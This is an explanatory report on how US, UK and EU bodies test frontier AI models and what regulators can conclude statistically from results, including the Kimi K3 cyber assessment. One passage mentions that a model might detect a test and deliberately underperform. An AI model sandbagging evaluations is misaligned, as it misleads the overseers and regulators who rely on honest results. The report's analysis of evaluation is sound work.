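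Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit, sued for federal records under the Freedom of Information Act, and the two sides reached an agreement in September. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, the administration has since declined to produce key documents despite the agreement. The refusal came in a letter from the Office of the National Cyber Director. Cairncross, who runs that office, is also one of the two White House officials who would oversee the centre's senior staff.

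The government has good reasons to keep parts of such a framework secret. A detailed list of cyber tests could help a developer prepare for them, or show an attacker what the government can't detect. Those reasons don't apply to the length of the review, the definition of a covered model or the rules for releasing results. Without knowing these, outsiders can't tell whether all five companies receive the same treatment, or whether a company that took part gave the government everything it asked for.

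Developers have also promised to police themselves. In *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, Robles (2026) reported that the vice president praised the administration for preferring to work with AI companies instead of regulating them. Trump had asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. According to the Associated Press, the administration has not said how it will monitor them. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* reported that Trump announced the force in early October, after meeting the heads of the largest companies. A centre that answers to the same White House might struggle to publish evidence that a company had broken its promises.

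### Britain's institute

UK AISI is not independent of its government either, because it is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Ministers control its budget and can change its remit. They did this in February 2025, when they replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name and told it to focus more on crime and national security.

The British body has far more money than the American centre, roughly $80 million a year compared with $10 million. If a specialist costs $250,000 a year in pay and overheads, the British budget would cover 320 specialists and the American budget 40, leaving nothing for computing. A small centre depends more on outside partners to build its tests and has fewer people to check a developer's claims. It may also have to choose between testing a new model properly and testing it quickly.

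The two institutes differ more in what they publish. British reports cover American and Chinese models and include results that embarrass the institute. In its report on its July incident, for example, AISI disclosed errors in its own instructions. Chatham House credits the institute with world-leading technical credibility. Chatham House is a British think tank, but the publication record supports its opinion.

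This openness depends on the institute's habits and its ministers' tolerance. A future government could order it to publish less, and outsiders can't tell how many results it already withholds. If The Telegraph's report was right, the institute's access to American models can also depend on a foreign government that has no authority over the institute.

### Would a closer link to the White House help?

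Critics of the reported arrangement fear that officials could alter or tone down the centre's findings to please the technology industry. The findings cover subjects such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, where a delayed warning could do serious harm. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that she hoped to see nonpartisan or bipartisan experts in such institutions.

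Others think the centre would gain influence and perhaps money. This argument has some merit. A test result is of little use if nobody with power reads it, and a small unit inside NIST may struggle to get help from the intelligence agencies or the attention of a company's chief executive. Distance from the White House did not guarantee openness either. A former official says the Commerce Department held back results on DeepSeek's R1 for months in 2025.

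So far, the drawbacks and benefits are both mostly predictions. The extra money had not arrived by November, when the Associated Press still reported a budget of $10 million. There is also no public evidence that the White House has changed a test score. But a withheld report would be hard to detect, so the lack of known cases is only slightly reassuring about American closed models.

The centre could give the White House early access to its findings without giving it control over them. The Associated Press compared AI testing with car safety testing, in which government researchers crash vehicles, analyse the data and share it with the public. NIST has promised that AITE will similarly post the results of every model submitted. CAISSI could commit to publishing an unclassified summary of each evaluation within, say, 60 days of the model's release, and explain in general terms why it had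 removed anything.

The centre could also publish a digital fingerprint of each report on the day its staff finish it. A fingerprint is a short code, calculated from the text, that changes if anyone edits even one word. When the report came out, readers could check that it was the version the staff had written. If the report never came out, Congress would at least know from the fingerprint that it existed. The centre would need a separate fingerprint for each section, so that removing a dangerous detail from one would not prevent readers from checking the others.

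## What can a regulator conclude from the results?

A test result may lead an official to delay a release, order a fix, warn companies or buy a product. Each decision depends on a particular claim about the model, and good evidence for one claim may be nearly useless for another. Here are five claims that a regulator might need to establish about Wren, Alder's imaginary model, and its rival Heron:

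| Claim | Evidence it needs | Common mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Wren can break into a small company's network | One genuine success, with a record of the conditions | Assuming that it would succeed often |
| Wren can't do this | Repeated failure despite serious efforts to make it succeed | Treating a few cheap attempts as proof |
| Wren is safer than Heron | Results for both on the same hazard under the same conditions, with a gap too large for chance | Treating "no significant difference" as equal safety |
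| Wren gives harmful answers to fewer than 1% of requests | A random sample large enough to put the whole interval below 1% | Comparing only the average with the threshold |
| Alder's published score is accurate | A rerun with Alder's version, questions and settings | Treating a different score from a different set-up as proof of a false claim |

The last claim is the easiest to check if the developer has published an exact score and set-up. A vaguer claim, such as Z.ai's statement that GLM-5.2 was roughly between two Claude models, can't be checked until someone decides which tests should count.

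### Why one success outweighs many failures

If an agent completes an attack once, it is capable of that attack under those conditions, provided the tester has ruled out cheating and recorded any help the agent received, such as a password or a starting point inside the network. Further failures don't change that conclusion, but they help show how often the agent would succeed.

A failed test shows that a model failed with one prompt, scaffold and budget, not that every reasonable attempt would fail. Better elicitation might have changed the result, or the model might have detected the test and deliberately underperformed. A model can also fail by chance. One that succeeds in 10% of attempts will fail ten times in a row about 35% of the time (0.9^10 ≈ 0.35).

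If Wren's progress stops early and a token budget ten times as large makes no difference, a lack of tokens probably doesn't explain the failure. If Wren also fails at the separate steps of the attack, even with hints, that explanation is even less likely. But if Wren was still making progress when its tokens ran out, a regulator can conclude little about its limits from the failure.

The European Union's Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, has rules meant to prevent weak attempts to draw out a model's dangerous abilities. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), signatories must use elicitation methods that are at least state of the art and that match the abilities of the people who might misuse the model. The match matters because an afternoon of testing can't rule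 out what a criminal group might achieve in three months. Meeting these requirements could mean giving the model more computing time, better tools or extra training.

One harmful answer is enough for a regulator to conclude that a safeguard can fail, but even a long run of refusals doesn't show that it will withstand the next attempt to bypass it. *Artificial Intelligence*, a November 2026 report by the US Government Accountability Office, said that the agency had used common AI platforms to create viable attack plans in covert tests.

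### What the Kimi K3 assessment established

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its parameters, or weights, by 27 July. The British and American institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, published their joint assessment on 23 July, before the weights were due. They called the results preliminary and could run only a selection of cyber tests because of how the model was hosted.

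Their main results were:

| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones (simulated company network) | Completed in 1 of 10 attempts | The two best completed it in 6 and 7 of 10 |
| ExploitBench, full control of the target | 0 of 41 tasks | 20 of 41 on average |

The single success settles whether Kimi K3 can complete this attack, but says little about how often it would. The institutes gave no interval for the success rate, though it is easy to calculate one. The usual standard error formula works badly with so few attempts, since it would put the lower limit below zero. An exact method finds the true rates that are compatible with one success in ten. The lower limit is the rate p at which one or more successes would occur only 2.5% of the time:

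1 − (1 − p)^10 = 0.025, so p = 0.3%.

The upper limit is the rate at which there would be no more than one success only 2.5% of the time:

(1 − p)^10 + 10p(1 − p)^9 = 0.025, so p = 45%.

The 95% interval therefore runs from about 0.3% to 45%. If attempts are independent, an attacker who wants a 90% chance of at least one success would need about four attempts at the upper limit and about 900 at the lower. Each attempt can use up to 100 million tokens, so the interval is consistent with either a cheap attack or a very expensive one.

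The same ten attempts are better evidence that Kimi K3 was behind the best model. If the two models were equally good, a gap at least as large as 1 success versus 7 would occur only about 2% of the time. For the model with 6 successes, the figure is about 6%, so that comparison is less certain.

The ExploitBench result gives an upper limit for Kimi K3's true rate of full control, which is the rate at which 41 failures in a row would happen only 5% of the time:

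(1 − p)^41 = 0.05, so p = 7%.

This is a one-sided limit with 95% confidence, and it applies only to similar tasks attempted with similar effort. All 41 tasks use known flaws in Chrome's V8 engine, so they are not a random sample of the software attackers might target. Even for V8, a 7% limit is not very reassuring, because at that rate an attacker who tried 50 such flaws would succeed at least once about 97% of the time. The true rate may be far lower, but 41 failures are too few to show it.

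News reports emphasised different parts of the assessment. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, led with the comparison, while TechInformed's headline, *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, was about the single success. Both headlines were accurate. The comparison would matter more to an official assessing the two countries' AI industries, and the single success would matter more to someone responsible for protecting small companies.

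The testers concluded from this success only that Kimi K3 could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" without human help, if someone directed it to do so and gave it initial access. Their simulated network had no active defenders or defensive tools, did not penalise actions that would set off alarms, and contained a deliberate path for the attack. Most of these conditions made it easier to attack than a well-run company's network, but a real attacker could help the model when it got stuck.

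The institutes also found that Kimi K3's safeguards didn't prevent it from attempting attacks. This matters less for an open-weight model because users can remove its safeguards. Moonshot has since released the weights, and no government can recall every copy. Four days was enough time to warn network owners, but not enough for most of them to fix their networks.

### How many trials show that failures are rare?

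Regulators often want to know that something bad happens less than a certain proportion of the time. The calculation is the same as for the 41 failed exploits. If n trials produce no failures, the tester can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below p when

(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05.

For small rates, n is about 3 divided by p, which statisticians call the rule of three. A single failure raises the number considerably:

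| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10% or more | 29 | 46 |
| 5% or more | 59 | 93 |
| 1% or more | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% or more | 2,995 | About 4,740 |

Certifying a failure rate below 1% takes about 300 trials without a failure. Published government tests of safeguards can be much smaller. For example, CAISI's test of GLM-5.2 used 30 openly malicious requests. Even if a model refused all 30, a tester could rule out only failure rates above about 9.5%.

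The trials also have to be independent and drawn at random from the requests that matter. Three hundred rewordings of one question are closer to one trial than to 300 independent ones. A random sample of ordinary requests can't show how often safeguards would fail against attackers, because attackers search for requests that get past them.

A strict test will also reject good products. If Wren's true failure rate is 0.5%, it meets the 1% standard but has only a 22% chance of getting through 299 trials without a failure. The regulator could instead allow up to four failures in about 915 trials. This gives the same confidence that the rate is below 1% and raises Wren's chance of passing to about half, but it requires three times as many trials.

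Repeated submissions can produce a lucky pass as well as a lucky score. A model with a failure rate of exactly 1% has a 5% chance of passing the 299-trial test. If 20 such versions are submitted and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. A regulator should therefore count every submission, or require a larger sample after each failed test.

### Thresholds and comparisons

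Suppose a law restricts any model that can complete The Last Ones in more than 20% of attempts. Kimi K3's interval, based on ten attempts, is 0.3% to 45%. That range includes 20%, so the result doesn't show whether the model is over the threshold. The government can restrict Kimi K3 if the developer has to prove that the model is below 20%, but not if the government has to prove that it is above 20%. Lawmakers therefore need to decide in advance which side has the burden of proof.

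More attempts would help. If the true rate is 10%, a tester would need about 85 attempts for an 80% chance of showing that it is below 20%. At 100 million tokens each, that could take 8.5 billion tokens for one model on one simulated network. Officials would still have to decide whether 20% on this network is the point at which the real danger becomes unacceptable, because testing cannot settle that.

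Comparisons require large samples too. UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, compared Moonshot's newer model with one Anthropic released in June. The tests used new simulated networks with stronger security. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Kimi K3.1 Pro completed one network, Doing Life, in 3 of 10 attempts and Mythos 5 in 2.

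Kimi succeeded in three of ten attempts and the other model in two, which doesn't show that Kimi is better. Because the total number of successes was odd, one model had to come out ahead even if the two were equally good. If the true success rates were 30% and 20%, a tester would need about 290 attempts with each model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. "Comparably" is a fair description of the result, but ten attempts with each model can't prove that they are equal either.

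The difference between "similar" and "not shown to be different" has legal consequences. According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signatories must have independent outsiders evaluate their models unless they can't find a qualified evaluator or can show that a model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies with the Code. Similar benchmark performance is part of the case that a model is "similarly safe".

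Suppose Wren and Heron each give harmful answers to 2 of 50 requests. Their failure rates are both 4%, but the difference between them has a standard error of 3.9 points. Wren's true failure rate could therefore be almost 8 points higher than Heron's, even though their scores are the same. To show that Wren is similarly safe, Alder should first state the largest acceptable difference, then test enough requests to rule out anything larger.

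A regulator who calls one model "safer" than another also needs to specify the hazard. GLM-5.2 resisted all the publicly known hijacking attacks that CAISI tried on it, but it never refused when CAISI told it to build attacks. The first result might reassure a company choosing an email assistant, while a police force worried about cybercrime would care about the second.

### What the European Union can do with a result

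The EU has the strongest legal powers to test general-purpose models. Under *Article 92* of the AI Act, the European Commission's AI Office can evaluate a model to check whether its developer is complying with the law when the developer's own information isn't enough. It can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, which are risks serious enough to affect the EU as a whole. The office can appoint independent experts to do the testing.

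European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how this works:

1. The Commission decides what access it needs and gives the developer a deadline. The access can include the model's weights, its source code and the servers that run it, and can match what the developer's own staff have.
2. The Commission can make the developer switch off any logging that would record the tests. This would help to keep private questions from leaking, though the Commission would still need a way to confirm that the logging was off.
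3. If the Commission appoints outside experts, it checks whether they have had contracts with the developer or its competitors in at least the previous 12 months. The developer can object to an expert.
4. If the Commission considers a fine, the developer gets at least 21 days to answer its preliminary findings.

In urgent cases, the Commission can act before it opens formal proceedings and can keep a model off the market. But it needs both a risk of serious damage and initial evidence that the developer has broken the Act. A high score on a hacking test isn't enough by itself, because a developer can build a dangerous model and still meet its legal duties. The score would give the Commission a reason to ask what the developer had done about the danger.

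Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that these powers took effect only on 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million. Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* dates the detailed rules to 10 August. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*.

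The AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, Mätzler reported on 2 December in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing, but it does not appear to have announced an evaluation of any model under Article 92.

Capacity may limit the Office more than the law does. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff in July. A small unit can't test every model thoroughly, so developers and the evaluators they hire will have to provide much of the evidence.

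### What makes the evidence good enough?

The EU's main standards for that evidence are in the safety chapter of its *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). According to the guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, the Code requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024) had proposed these three standards and a fourth, portability (how easily other organisations can use a test), when there were no standards for tests of this kind.

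The Code applies to the companies that sign it and not to government institutes, but its standards are a useful way to judge the Kimi K3 assessment:

- Internal validity means that the result reflects what the testers meant to measure and not a fault in the test. The exploit score has some support here, because Kimi K3 earned partial credit on ExploitBench. A set-up that had failed completely would have earned almost nothing. But the unusual hosting leaves some doubt about whether the model performed at its best.
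- The claim to external validity is modest, because the institutes applied the result only to weakly defended systems. That is about as far as their simulated network could take them.
- Reproducibility means that someone else can repeat the test and get a similar result. ExploitBench is public and so are Kimi K3's weights, so outsiders can now check that part. To repeat the network attack, they would need the same simulated network.

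UK AISI planned to test Kimi K3 in the same way as other open-weight models once the weights were released. Rerunning the tests on the institute's own machines could show whether the hosting had affected the first result.

The French institute advises testers to settle first what decision a result will inform. That advice also applies to officials. For example, if the Kimi K3 testers had needed to establish a success rate, they would have known in advance that ten attempts were too few.

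### The American bill and government purchasing

The American centre has no comparable power to demand a model. A bill by Representative Jay Obernolte would establish the centre in law, making it harder for a commerce secretary to close or remake it. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the House science committee approved the bill unanimously in June. The bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, twice the centre's 2026 budget, and rename the centre again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation.

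Obernolte called $20 million "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, but withdrew the amendment until Congress had a better idea of the cost. He also withdrew an amendment that would have removed a limit on how many technical experts the centre could hire. Funding and staffing affect the quality of the centre's results because the sample sizes above require computing power and staff.

The bill does not guarantee that the centre could test a model if its developer refused. Obernolte is also working with Representative Lori Trahan on a broader draft that combines the bill with safety provisions for the most advanced models and would override many state AI laws. If Congress doesn't pass the June bill before its current term ends in January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

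Governments can use test results without any new law when they buy AI. An agency can require a vendor to reach a certain score, but it first has to decide which mistakes matter most. The network's guide gives the example of software that screens job applicants. Suppose 50 of 1,000 applicants are strong candidates, and the agency tests two products:

| | Applicants selected | Strong candidates among them | Share of strong candidates found | Share of selections that are strong |
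|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product A | 200 | 45 | 90% | 23% |
| Product B | 40 | 36 | 72% | 90% |

An agency that can interview 200 people should prefer Product A, because it misses only five strong candidates. An agency that can interview only 40 will get more from Product B. No general benchmark can determine which product suits a particular agency, and neither column shows whether a product treats applicants of different races fairly.

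AITE could help buyers with this, since an agency could offer it a private dataset from its own work. But NIST states that it does not approve, recommend or endorse any product, and that nobody should present its results as an endorsement. A vendor whose model came first on an AITE test can say so, but it can't advertise the model as approved by the US government. The buying agency is still responsible for deciding whether the score is good enough.

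### Why a model is not like a crash-tested car

A regulator can apply a testbed's results to every deployed copy of the tested model that has the same weights and safeguards. If the developer changes either, the new version needs its own test. Results on how well the safeguards resist misuse can also become outdated without any change to the model, because attackers learn from earlier attempts.

An AI model can change the day after a test while keeping its name. Its developer may retrain it, alter its filters or standing instructions, or connect it to new tools. Another company may host a compressed version. Users can retrain an open-weight model, and attackers can get more out of an unchanged model by building a better scaffold.

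Under the new EU regulation, the Commission can reopen proceedings if a model's systemic risks change significantly or if the original decision relied on wrong or incomplete information. But noticing such a change is difficult. An agency can compare digital fingerprints of two sets of open weights, but for a closed model it usually has to rely on the developer to report an update.

A purchasing contract could tie the result to a named version and require notice of any change. After each update, the agency would need another 299 trials without a failure to certify again that the failure rate is below 1%. With monthly updates, that is about 3,600 trials a year. Automatic scoring makes that many trials manageable for short questions, but much less so for an attack that uses 100 million tokens.

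Some findings also last longer than others. Kimi K3's one success will remain evidence of what the weights Moonshot released can do. The finding that the best Chinese model was well behind its American rivals needed an update within five months. By December, UK AISI estimated that the lag in cyber skills had stayed at roughly four to seven months, but that open-weight models had become more capable. The new tests also included some of the defences that had been missing in July. According to AIAIAI.FYI, Kimi K3.1 Pro got past real-time antivirus software and patched machines in some attempts. A company that had relied on such defences after reading the July assessment would need to reconsider.
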